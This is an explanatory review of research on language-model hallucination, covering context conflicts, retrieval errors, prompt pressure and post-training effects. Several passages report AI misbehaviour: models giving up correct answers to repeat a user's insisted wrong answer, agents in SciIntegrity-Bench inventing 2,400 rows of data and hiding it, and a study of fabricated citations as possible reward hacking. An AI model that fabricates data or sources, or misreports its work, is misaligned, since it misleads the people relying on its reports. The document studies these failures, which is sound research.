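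Hu and colleagues explain these errors as shortcuts learned from training text. In their model, a prompt z activates several cues k, each of which can call up a task t, and the probability of an answer y is a weighted sum over these pairs:

P(y|z) = Σ P(k,t|z) · P(y|z,k,t)

If the prompt doesn't change the relative weights, they follow how often each pair occurred in training. The wrong answer then beats the right one when its pair was more common and leads to its answer at least as confidently. "Special relativity" usually appears near "Einstein", so the word "not" may have little effect.

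The theory's weak point is its assumption that the prompt doesn't change the weights. A model that fails to use the decisive evidence will rely on patterns from training, but the theory doesn't explain why it fails to use that evidence. Hu and colleagues also didn't measure the training frequencies. They did check whether models simply preferred famous names, but error rates in all eight settings were lower when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The researchers suspect that more specific associations, such as those between a person and an award, cause the errors.

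ScientistQA can't measure the effect of pressure to answer, because every question required a choice between two names and an unsure model couldn't decline. Some evidence suggests that many errors would have remained even if models could decline. Standard methods for detecting hallucinations from a model's uncertainty scored only 0.53–0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so its wrong answers looked about as certain as its right ones.

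### When memory and document disagree

Learned associations can also override information in the prompt. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car behind. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, with the decisive information in the prompt, Gemini was wrong on 3.6%, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek's chat model on 36.4%.

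In RAG, the retrieved page may contradict a fact the model remembers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares earlier experiments whose results differed widely. In a 2021 experiment, researchers swapped one name for another in a passage, and models still gave the answer they remembered 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment, the contradicting text was fluent, and models followed it 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The amount of evidence also matters. In a 2022 study that supplied 50–100 passages, models answered from memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases.

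A model should follow a document only if the document is correct. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also cites a test of GPT-5.2 on tasks that required knowledge stored in its weights. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible text contradicting that knowledge. The model had the answer in its weights but gave false answers grounded in the added text.

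The opposite error, keeping an outdated answer from training despite a correct document, seems most likely where retrieval should help most. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the model's resistance better than the fact's popularity did. One possible reason is that the training data contain several versions of such a fact, though that would seem to make the model less certain of its answer.

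Researchers have also looked for this conflict in the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that some heads promote the remembered answer and others promote the answer in the text. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict changes only slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably towards either source, and the effects of several adjustments don't simply add up.

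The internal signs of errors despite knowledge are also weak. Simhi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their models' internal states to distinguish correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge. It was right about 50% of the time for the milder prompts and 60–70% for snowballing, compared with 33% by chance. This suggests the two kinds of error differ somewhat inside the model, but not clearly enough to sort individual errors reliably.

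### Similar passages and scattered facts

Passages that resemble the right one can distract a model even if they contradict nothing. ScientistQA tests a simple case of this, in which the model receives two very similar profiles and must pick the one that fits. There were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%, for DeepSeek without reasoning. One similar text therefore rarely misleads current leading models.

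Real retrieval returns more passages, and smaller models handle them less well. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti tested three small models on 1,200 HotpotQA questions. Each question comes with eight distractor paragraphs and two paragraphs that together contain the answer. The prompt told the models to say so if the context was insufficient. The researchers kept each model fixed and switched from a weaker retriever to a stronger one, which combined two search methods and reordered the results.

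| Model | Retriever | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Weaker | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stronger | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Weaker | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Stronger | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaker | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stronger | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

Better retrieval increased both correct answers and hallucinations in all three models, because they abstained less. Per hundred questions, Qwen attempted about 18 more, giving a net increase of 11 or 12 correct answers and nearly seven hallucinations. Gemma gave about nine more correct answers and 30 more hallucinations. The stronger retriever seems to have given Gemma enough relevant text to prompt an answer, but often not enough to get it right.

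HotpotQA doesn't show whether the distractors or the need to combine two paragraphs caused the errors. The stronger retriever still missed many supporting paragraphs, so the model sometimes didn't have the full answer.

Combining facts is difficult even when the retriever finds all of them. One question in the study by Mala and colleagues concerns the queen who launched the Danish royal yacht *Dannebrog*. To name the other country where she was queen between 1918 and 1944, the model has to identify her as Queen Alexandrine and then connect her with Iceland. Neither a passage about the launch nor one about Iceland would be enough alone.

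The PRISM benchmark includes a category for cases where a model has the necessary facts but fails to combine them. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 24.7% in this category, compared with 5.6% on tasks designed to test missing knowledge. The rates were 19.7% and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 17.2% and 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the category is very broad, covering mathematics, code and summarisation, and only 117 of its 2,995 items belong to the subtask that chains facts together. The figures show that supplying the facts doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but they don't measure how often models fail to connect retrieved passages.

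### Is the retriever or the generator at fault?

To attribute an error, an investigator needs to know whether the decisive passage reached the model. If it did, the generator failed to use it. If it didn't, the retriever failed, but a generator that then made a false claim also contributed to the error, since it could have abstained. Assigning each error to a single component therefore misses the cases where both failed.

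Researchers have tried several ways to trace these errors to their causes. Mala and colleagues swapped the retriever and kept the generator fixed. Magesh and colleagues checked the legal tools' hallucinations against the retrieved documents. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) varied several components at once and also asked a language model to name the cause of each error.

Kim and Lee took 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the Ministry of Economy and Finance and used the officials' replies as reference answers. They tested all 12 combinations of three retrievers, two rerankers (programs that reorder the search results) and two generators, GPT-4o and LG's EXAONE 3.5. The generator always received the top 20 documents. Retrieval helped GPT-4o only modestly, raising its share of fully correct answers from 10.4% to 12.5–13.8% and lowering its share of clearly wrong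 ones from 48.5% to 41–43%.

A GPT-4o judge then classified the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 71–73% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpretation of the law and 26–28% to poor retrieval. For EXAONE, it attributed 40–66% to misinterpretation, depending on the configuration. Kim and Lee conclude that better retrieval alone won't fix GPT-4o's main problem.

The judge couldn't have established this, because its prompt, as printed in the paper, contains the question and the two answers but not the retrieved documents. It could detect that an answer cited the wrong law, but not whether the right law had been available. Retrieval probably contributed to far more than 28% of the errors. For 52–56% of the questions, none of the laws cited by the officials appeared among the top 200 results, so the generator can't have received them.

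Kim and Lee's statistical analysis gives better evidence. For each configuration, they modelled the probability P of a given outcome, such as a wrong answer, as

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ · Recall@200 + β₂ · NDCG@20.

Recall@200 is the share of the needed laws that appear in the top 200 results. NDCG@20 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how high those laws rank among the 20 documents the generator receives. In all six GPT-4o configurations, the odds of a wrong answer were 62% to 87% lower with a perfect NDCG@20 score than with a score of zero. This is consistent with errors depending heavily on whether the right law reaches the model and how prominently it appears.

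Kim and Lee also report fewer correct answers when the search found more of the relevant law, which they attribute to information overload. That relationship was statistically significant in only two of the 12 configurations. The generator also received 20 documents regardless of how many relevant laws the search found, so higher recall didn't give it more text.

### Supplying the decisive passage alone

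A more direct test uses the cell of the six-cell experiment in which the context is sufficient and the model is invited to abstain. It keeps only the passage needed to answer the question, so that no other text can distract the model. If the question needs several facts, the passage should state them all together so that the model doesn't have to connect separate documents.

A correct answer under these conditions suggests that the original error came from the search, the surrounding passages or the pressure in the original prompt. If the model abstains, it has failed to use the evidence but hasn't made a false statement. A false answer points to misreading, a conflicting memory or a grading error, though a habit of guessing may still explain why the model didn't abstain.

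The neighbouring cell, in which the model has the same passage but must answer, helps to separate these causes. If a model abstains when invited to but answers wrongly when told to answer, it has failed to use the passage in both cases, and the pressure to answer accounts for the false statement. If it gives the same wrong answer under both prompts, failure to use the passage is the more likely explanation.

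The experimenter can then add the complications back one at a time, by including similar passages, splitting the facts between two documents, or choosing questions that the model answers differently without the documents. Any increase in errors after a change measures the effect of that complication.

The ScientistQA condition with supplied profiles comes close to this control, but the model still had to choose a name. Supplying the profiles reduced the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning from 699 to 5.

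## With the evidence held fixed, how far does pressure in the prompt change the answer?

Even when the documents stay the same, pressure in the prompt changes some models' answers greatly and others' hardly at all. In the published experiment closest to the six-cell design, the accuracy of Nvidia's Nemotron fell from 73% to 40% when a user insisted on a wrong answer, even though the model had text containing the right one. Google's Gemma lost about two percentage points under the same treatment. Insistence also made some models abstain more often.

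### Replaying a model's own wrong answer

Pagadala and colleagues studied what happens when a chatbot has already given a wrong answer and then receives better evidence. They used 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, Nemotron 3 Nano from Nvidia, Gemma 4 from Google and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI.

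Each model first answered every question closed-book. If it gave a wrong answer, the researchers kept the question for that model and replayed the wrong answer, which they called a hint, in a new conversation. They used four wordings, where c stands for the wrong answer:

- No hint.
- A hedged hint, in which the model's earlier turn reads "My best guess is c, but I'm not sure."
- A confident hint, in which the model's earlier turn reads "The answer is c."
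- An insistent hint, in which the user writes "I'm certain the answer is c. Please confirm it."

The experiment tested each wording under four evidence conditions: no text, answer-free text, partial evidence (passages from relevant documents that lacked the answer), and text that included the answer. For a given model and question, the passages and their order stayed the same under every wording. The experiment covered 709 questions and 1,843 model-question pairs, totaling 26,665 cells.

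The system prompt always allowed the model to respond that it could not determine the answer, so the pressure comes from the conversation rather than from an instruction to answer.

### Text that lacks the answer

The table shows how often each model committed to a single answer, averaged over the wordings. This is close to the attempt rate.

| Model | No text | Answer-free text | Partial evidence | Text with the answer |
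|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.6% | 44.1% | 63.1% | 97.9% |
| Nemotron | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Gemma | 90.5% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 98.7% |
| gpt-oss | 68.7% | 67.0% | 77.8% | 97.4% |

When the text lacked the answer, Nemotron still committed to one in 98.6% of responses and abstained in 0.6%, while Gemma committed in 41.8% and abstained in 57.8%. After a confident or insistent hint, Nemotron's accuracy with the answer in the text was no higher than the gain from adding it, so almost none of its answers were right when the text lacked it.

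Nemotron almost never abstained, as the strict missing-facts view predicts for a model that lacks the answer. However, a habit of answering learned in training could produce the same result, as it could for gpt-5.4's closed-book errors. Gemma often declined when the evidence was missing, which is closer to the strict pressure view.

Partial evidence made Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss answer more often than answer-free text did. It also made them less likely to repeat the hint. After a confident hint, 81.8% of the four models' committed answers repeated it when the text was answer-free, compared with 53.2% when the evidence was partial. The extra clues seem to have encouraged the models to answer while drawing them away from the old answer. Some of these new answers may have been right, because partial evidence can support an inference without stating the answer.

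The clearest evidence of the conversation's effect comes from Gemma. When the text did not contain the answer and the prompt gave no hint, Gemma abstained on 383 of about 540 questions, or 71%. When a confident hint was added to the same questions and passages, it still abstained on 190 of those 383. It repeated the hint on 160, gave a different wrong answer on 31, and produced no usable response on two. Gemma switched the other way, from an answer or a failed response to an abstention, on only about 20 questions, so random variation between samples is unlikely to explain most of the change.

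The hint turned abstentions into false answers without removing any evidence, but pressure may not be the only cause. The hint also supplies a specific answer, and a model could treat its own earlier statement as evidence. Under the scoring rule, the hint might raise the model's estimate of p, its chance of being right, as well as lower the threshold for answering. Comparing it with a hint that encourages an answer without naming one would help separate these effects.

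The table can't show whether answer-free text itself made models more or less willing to answer, because of the screening bias described earlier. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered wrongly when tested closed-book, and they didn't ask those questions again without a hint, so every response in the "No text" column followed a hint.

### Text that contains the answer

When the text contains the answer, a well-functioning model should be able to reject the hint. Three of the four models nearly always rejected a confident hint. The next table gives accuracy without a hint, then the net change in percentage points with one.

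| Model | Questions | Correct, no hint | Change after confident hint | Change after insistent hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 93.7% | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron | 523 | 73.2% | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma | 542 | 96.5% | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | 493 | 94.9% | −2.0 | −12.6 |

Nemotron answered 383 questions correctly without a hint. With a confident hint, it lost 102 of those correct answers, 82 of them by repeating the hint's wrong answer, and gained 18 on other questions. With an insistent hint, it lost 179, 166 of them by repeating the wrong answer, and gained seven.

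The model had already answered correctly from the same passages, so missing facts can't explain these losses. With the hint, it replaced a correct answer with a false one, which also distinguishes these errors from guesses made without evidence. The hint therefore affected which answer the model gave as well as whether it answered.

Differences between the question sets don't explain Nemotron's result. On the 122 questions that all four models answered wrongly closed-book, Nemotron repeated an insistent hint 51 times, while the other three models did so one to four times each. But each model received its own wrong answer as the hint, and some wrong answers may be more tempting than others.

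Nemotron also made many errors when the prompt didn't suggest a wrong answer. Given text that contained the answer, it almost always answered, but only 73.2% of its answers were right. The researchers required each text to contain the answer but didn't verify that it supplied every step needed to reach it. Some texts may therefore have been insufficient, although the other three models answered at least 93% of their own questions correctly.

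### When insistence produces abstention

When a user insisted on a wrong answer, gpt-oss no longer gave the correct answer to 67 questions that it had answered correctly without a hint. It abstained on 34 of them, just over half, repeated the user's wrong answer on 19, gave a different wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on two.

The effect was larger when the text did not contain the answer. Compared with no hint, an insistent user raised the abstention rate by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. A confident hint lowered it by 6.7 points for both models, though the interval for Qwen3.5 reaches zero. A confident hint lowered Gemma's rate by 31.9 points, but an insistent user barely changed it. Nemotron almost never abstained with any wording.

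A single scale of "pressure" therefore can't describe these prompts. One explanation is that models treat insistence as a reason to doubt the claim. Another is that the insistent prompt changes the task by asking the model to confirm a claim. A reply that it can't confirm the claim counts as an abstention, but may be an accurate response.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the insistent hint differs from the others in both speaker and wording. A later test of Qwen3.5 and Nemotron with search tools kept the wording constant by placing the same hedged sentence in either the user's turn or the model's. Moving it to the user's turn made Qwen3.5 repeat the error seven points more often and Nemotron seven points less often. This suggests that the speaker has no consistent effect when the hint is hedged, but it doesn't show whether the speaker matters when the hint is insistent.

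Each cell also contains only one response per question, so the reported intervals cover variation between questions but not between repeated answers. Scoring can create false effects too. In a side test of a small model, the grading program marked every answer after a hint wrong because it rejected the source markers specified in the prompt. With the markers removed, all 800 answers in that test were correct, with or without a hint.

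### Search agents with the passage in hand

Real assistants usually have to find their own evidence, so Pagadala and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents that could issue queries and open pages for up to 20 rounds. On 100 questions, a wrong hint raised the share of answers matching it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron.

Better search results did little to correct the errors. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the agents' recall of documents containing the answer by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6.

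A smaller experiment tested where the process failed, using 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, each with and without a hint. In one condition, a page containing the answer appeared at the top of the first search results, yet each agent opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the episodes. In another, the agents received the decisive passage directly in their input. Accuracy was then 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than when they received a neutral passage the same way.

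Nemotron gained less because it often failed to answer. In 19 of 51 episodes, it searched until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned an empty response even when the researchers removed the search tool and asked for a final answer. It had the decisive passage from the start, and with the same passages and no search tool, it had answered correctly 93 of 104 times.

Pressure to answer can't explain an empty response. A scorer that counts only false statements would treat an empty response as error-free, so the same model that almost never abstained without tools would appear more cautious with them. These runs also had reasoning turned off, and the strict scorer rejected some correct answers because they were in bold type. Counting those as correct raises Nemotron's total with the decisive passage from 21 to 25, which still leaves a large gap.

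### A user who disputes the evidence

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of conflict with climate science in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They drew 770 claims from two editions of the US National Climate Assessment, a government report in which experts rate their confidence in each finding. Nineteen models, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, had to choose the experts' rating from four options ranging from very high to low.

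The researchers gave the models the claim either alone or with text from the report, adding first a description of the evidence, then the research gaps, and finally the experts' explanation of their confidence. They tested each of these four levels with a neutral prompt and with three kinds of pressure: a user's stated belief, a sceptical challenge, and an appeal to other researchers' opinions. The user always argued for a rating far from the right one.

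An appeal to authority reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on claims alone from 52.9% to 4.3%. Adding the description of the evidence raised it to 38.1%, and the full text to 58.6%. But partial evidence lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy under the same appeal, from 26.9% with the claim alone to 16.6% with the evidence and 11.7% with the research gaps. Its accuracy rose to 47.3% with the experts' explanation. Llama-3.1-8B followed a similar pattern. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a discussion of uncertainty makes it easier for a model to accept the user's interpretation when the text lacks the experts' final judgement.

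These results show that adding relevant text can make a model less resistant to pressure. They don't measure abstention, because the models had to choose one of four letters. The user's message also ended with "Please rate it accordingly," so a model that chose the user's rating may have been following that instruction without accepting the claim.

The scores without pressure also need careful interpretation, because the experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", and a model that always chose that option would score about as well as Mistral did on the neutral prompt. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, scored 54.2% both with and without an appeal to authority. Its score may have stayed the same only because it gave the same answer regardless of the input.

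### A transcript with nothing to find

A question that the evidence can't settle gives a sharper test of pressure to answer. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) used recordings of 51 people who read standard sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks," while holding one hand in cold or warm water. The models saw only a transcript and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain.

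The words were unrelated to the pain because the protocol assigned the sentences at random. De and Pavuluri also checked this with a simple classifier, which scored 0.489 from the words and 0.622 from the sound of the voice, where 0.5 is chance. A model with only the transcript therefore had no basis for a rating, regardless of its training.

With ordinary prompts, six of the seven models abstained on at least 99% of these transcripts. The researchers then added different kinds of pressure to the prompts, each in three phrasings. The "authority" prompts described a physician who urgently needed a number, and one version stated that abstaining was "not an option". Each model answered one transcript per speaker.

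| Model | Abstained, ordinary prompts | Abstained, authority prompts (range across phrasings) | Confident rating, authority prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 53% |
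| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% |

The evidence stayed the same, so the prompts caused the fall in abstention, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the exact wording. GPT-5.2 abstained 18% of the time under one phrasing and 100% under another. A test with only one of these phrasings could have made the model look either fragile or fully resistant.

The models also differed in their stated confidence. When GPT-5.2 gave a rating, its average stated confidence was 0.27, and in a follow-up test its rating was always 1. Such a response follows the instruction to give a number but indicates that the number means little. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B often stated a confidence of at least 0.7. After the words "10 inches", one model gave a pain score of 10 with complete confidence. A hospital system that stored only the rating would lose the information about confidence.

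All the ratings are grounding violations, but some were correct by chance. The speakers reported the lowest pain level, 1, in 46.9% of recordings, so a model that always guessed 1 would often be right. The confidence figures come from the models' outputs and may not match their internal uncertainty.

Pressure had little effect on Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, and the ordinary prompts gave no warning that Gemini would behave so differently from them.

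### An order to finish the task

Agents on long tasks can face stronger demands. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models research tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. In one, the agent had to analyse sensor readings and rank machines for maintenance, but the data file contained only column headings. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows from this file and recommended a maintenance schedule for machines that didn't exist.

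Yang and colleagues tested the effect of pressure by running three tasks with missing data under two system prompts. One prompt forbade the agent to stop because of errors, missing data or uncertainty, and told it to keep acting until it had written a report. The other omitted those instructions but kept the task. The seven models each attempted every task three times under each prompt, for 63 runs per prompt.

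| Outcome | With the order to finish | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Invented data and didn't disclose it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Removing the order hardly changed how often the agents invented data, but it greatly reduced how often they hid that they had done so. By the definitions used here, this is a large reduction in factual hallucination, because a report that labels its data as simulated doesn't claim they are real. The agents still didn't stop and report that the data were missing, which would have been the most useful response.

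Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining behaviour to a preference for completing tasks that persists without explicit pressure. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the task still asked for a report. Telling the model explicitly that it was welcome to stop early would show how much of the behaviour came from the request.

The behaviour also varied by model and task. According to the paper's abstract, all seven models generated synthetic data, but in its detailed records GPT-5.2 invented none in any of the 18 runs of this test. With the order to finish, the other six models invented data in every run of two tasks and in no run of the third. The third task supplied a week of real data, which was enough for a limited analysis. The 63 runs therefore provide much less evidence than 63 independent results would. The researchers labelled the outcomes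 themselves and didn't measure how well their judgements agreed.

### Does an instruction to abstain also remove correct answers?

Prompts can also tell a model to abstain rather than answer. Judging the effect of such a prompt requires counting the correct answers lost as well as the false ones avoided, because the model may withhold both.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares two methods at the same attempt rate, which it calls coverage, so that neither gains an advantage just by answering fewer questions. Any remaining advantage must come from fewer wrong answers or better choices about which answers to withhold.

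*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* compares four conditions on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which are all old models now. Of the 50 test questions, 10 had a clear answer in the supplied text and 40 called for abstention. Those 40 included some with no relevant text, some with conflicting sources and some that came with a demand for a confident answer.

The instruction to abstain reduced the share of items on which the models answered when they should have declined, from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo, from 38% to zero for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to zero for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also each declined one of the ten answerable questions. The paper reports this as a 10% loss, but with only ten questions, the true rate could be between about 2% and 40%.

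The benefit also depends on how many questions lack an answer. GPT-4o gave unsupported answers to 15 of the 40 questions it should have declined to answer. The instruction removed all 15 but also removed one correct answer. If 950 of 1,000 questions were answerable and the same rates applied, the instruction would remove about 19 unsupported answers and 95 correct ones. That would be worthwhile only if an unsupported answer were at least about five times as harmful as the loss of a correct one.

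The third condition replaced the instruction with an automatic check. The system sampled three answers and measured their agreement, A. It then reworded the question and measured how much the response changed, giving a stability score P. Finally, it calculated C, the share of the answer's main words that appeared in the supplied text. It blocked an answer if

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

was above 0.55. The check preserved all ten correct answers in every model, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o still gave an unsupported answer to seven of the ten questions with conflicting sources. The models had picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, so all three measures looked good. The fourth condition combined the check with the instruction, which removed those errors but brought back the unnecessary abstentions.

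The instruction's effect may also depend on its wording, which the study didn't vary, and on the model. In the no-context test described earlier, the instruction made GPT-4o abstain on all 100 questions but GPT-3.5-turbo on only 62.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In a side study with nine questions, Pagadala and colleagues told models to check any proposed answer against the evidence and abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Each model gave 72 responses, half of them with a passage containing the answer. Nemotron's false answers fell from 39 to 25 and its correct answers only from 31 to 29, so the instruction mostly removed errors. But when the researchers put the evidence in a system message instead of the user's message, the same instruction reduced Nemotron's false answers from 44 to 33 and its correct answers from 24 to 13. The scorer couldn't read 12 of the responses in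 that version, so some correct answers may have gone uncounted.

For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, false answers rose from 12 to 27 with the instruction, while abstentions fell from 21 to 13. The instruction may have encouraged the model to reason its way to an answer. The instruction also eliminated 12 unreadable responses, some of which may have contained errors that the scorer missed.

Training can make abstention more selective. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports training Qwen3-8B with equal rewards for a correct answer and an explicit statement of uncertainty, and no reward for a wrong answer. The model rarely abstained before this training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in one factual benchmark and 27.5% in a harder science benchmark. The researchers also tested the model when it was required to answer, and report that it had mainly abstained on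 questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

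## Does training create the pressure to answer?

Training can create pressure to answer. When researchers reward a model only for correct answers, it almost stops abstaining. With a different reward, it keeps abstaining but gives fewer correct answers. The evidence on released models is more mixed. Post-training sharply increased invented citations in one large experiment, but it improved abstention on many kinds of unanswerable question in another.

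### How to test for a learned habit

The most direct test is to change the reward, repeat the training and measure how often the model answers when it lacks the facts. Few outsiders can do this with a commercial model.

Another test compares saved versions of one open-weight model before and after post-training, which often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour answers like those judges preferred. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. Comparing versions shows whether behaviour changed, but not why, because post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions.

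Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and change the prompt. Like the pressure tests with fixed evidence, this alone shows only that a prompt can bring out a behaviour. But if the same prompt affects a base model (the model before post-training) differently from its post-trained versions, post-training has changed how the model responds to it.

### Invented citations before and after post-training

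Naboulsi (2026) combined the last two tests in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. If the judges who shape a model's training prefer answers that cite sources but don't check those sources, training could reward invented ones.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, divided equally into three groups:

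- Well-known sources, such as highly cited papers and Supreme Court opinions.
- Obscure but real sources, with 2 to 49 citations each.
- Sources that don't exist, so any citation offered in response is an invention.

Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints from three model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had a base model and three post-trained versions. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 responses. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

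A response counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation. For the obscure sources, the fabrication rate estimated with the statistical model was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% after the last stage of post-training. The rate also rose steeply in the other two groups.

Most of the rise in fabricated citations came during supervised fine-tuning. The odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high as in the base models after that stage, and 17 times as high after each of the next two. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers instead of a reward, so a reward can't be the main direct cause of the rise. The examples may still have taught the models that a good answer has sources.

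The base models are also a poor baseline for honesty, because they rarely cited anything. Averaged over the four prompts, they gave a citation in about 15% of responses, compared with about 74% for the post-trained versions. A model that cites in 15% of responses can't fabricate citations in more than 15%, however inaccurate its citations are. Post-training therefore raised something like the rate of attempting an answer, but a base model that gave no citation may have failed to follow the request rather than abstained.

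### What happens when the user asks for sources

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt. One version contained only the question, and another added "Please answer with at least two academic citations supporting your claim."

| Share of responses with an invented citation | Question only | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

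The request raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, an interaction of 47.8 points. The request didn't change the weights, so the post-trained models had the same parametric knowledge with and without it, and missing facts can't explain why their fabrication more than doubled.

Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, and the interaction fell to 41.5 points. The post-trained models behaved almost as before, but the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved differently from the other three base models. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The reason is unknown, but a model released as "base" may already behave like a post-trained one.

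Requesting citations might also increase fabrication just because it produces longer answers, which have more room for sources. A third prompt tested this by requesting at least three substantial paragraphs, with no mention of sources. The post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of these responses, compared with 73.8% when the prompt included a request for citations (a slightly different average from the one in the table). The 28.4-point gap is the estimated effect of requesting sources, beyond the effect of requesting a long answer.

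The 28.4-point estimate of this gap includes a correction for fabricated citations that an automatic database check had marked as real. Without the correction, the estimate is 12.6 points. Under the registered plan, citations that passed the check needed no further review, but Naboulsi checked 20 of them by hand and found that eight were fabricated. An AI judge with web search then re-examined 6,852 citations that had passed and classed 1,836 as fabrications. The correction raised the measured rate most for the prompt that requested citations, because those responses contained the most unreviewed citations. Both estimates are well above the five-point threshold set in advance.

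The judge made mistakes too. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi labelled, the judge found 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The direction of the differences is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

The long-answer control also doesn't equalise the number of citations. Responses averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt requested them and 0.97 when it asked only for a long answer, and each extra citation is another chance to invent one. In the fifteen-model analysis, adjusting for the number of citations cut the interaction's odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28 (1 would mean no interaction), so much of the effect apparently came from citing more often.

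The fourth prompt instead told models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. Across all twelve checkpoints, the share of responses with any citation fell from 67.7% with the question alone to 31.9% with this prompt. The size of the drop varied widely between models.

### Reward hacking or following instructions?

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure sources, where a real answer exists but the model probably can't recall it, but the prediction failed. With twelve checkpoints, the rise was not significantly steeper for obscure sources than for well-known ones, though the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the planned size. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep for obscure sources.

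This is evidence against a targeted form of reward hacking, but weaker evidence against a general pressure to answer. A model that can't recall an obscure paper is in much the same position as one asked for a paper that doesn't exist. Either way, it can admit that it has no source or invent one. A general habit of supplying sources would therefore increase fabrication in both cases.

Naboulsi also tested whether a careless judge would reward the behaviour. A simple program that used only surface features of the citations rated the post-trained response above the base response in 85.8% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A reward based on counting sources would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, but the experiment doesn't show that the models' developers used such a reward.

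Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions better, so a model that is asked for two sources and can't check whether they exist might invent them to comply. To distinguish this from reward hacking, an experimenter would have to change the reward during training.

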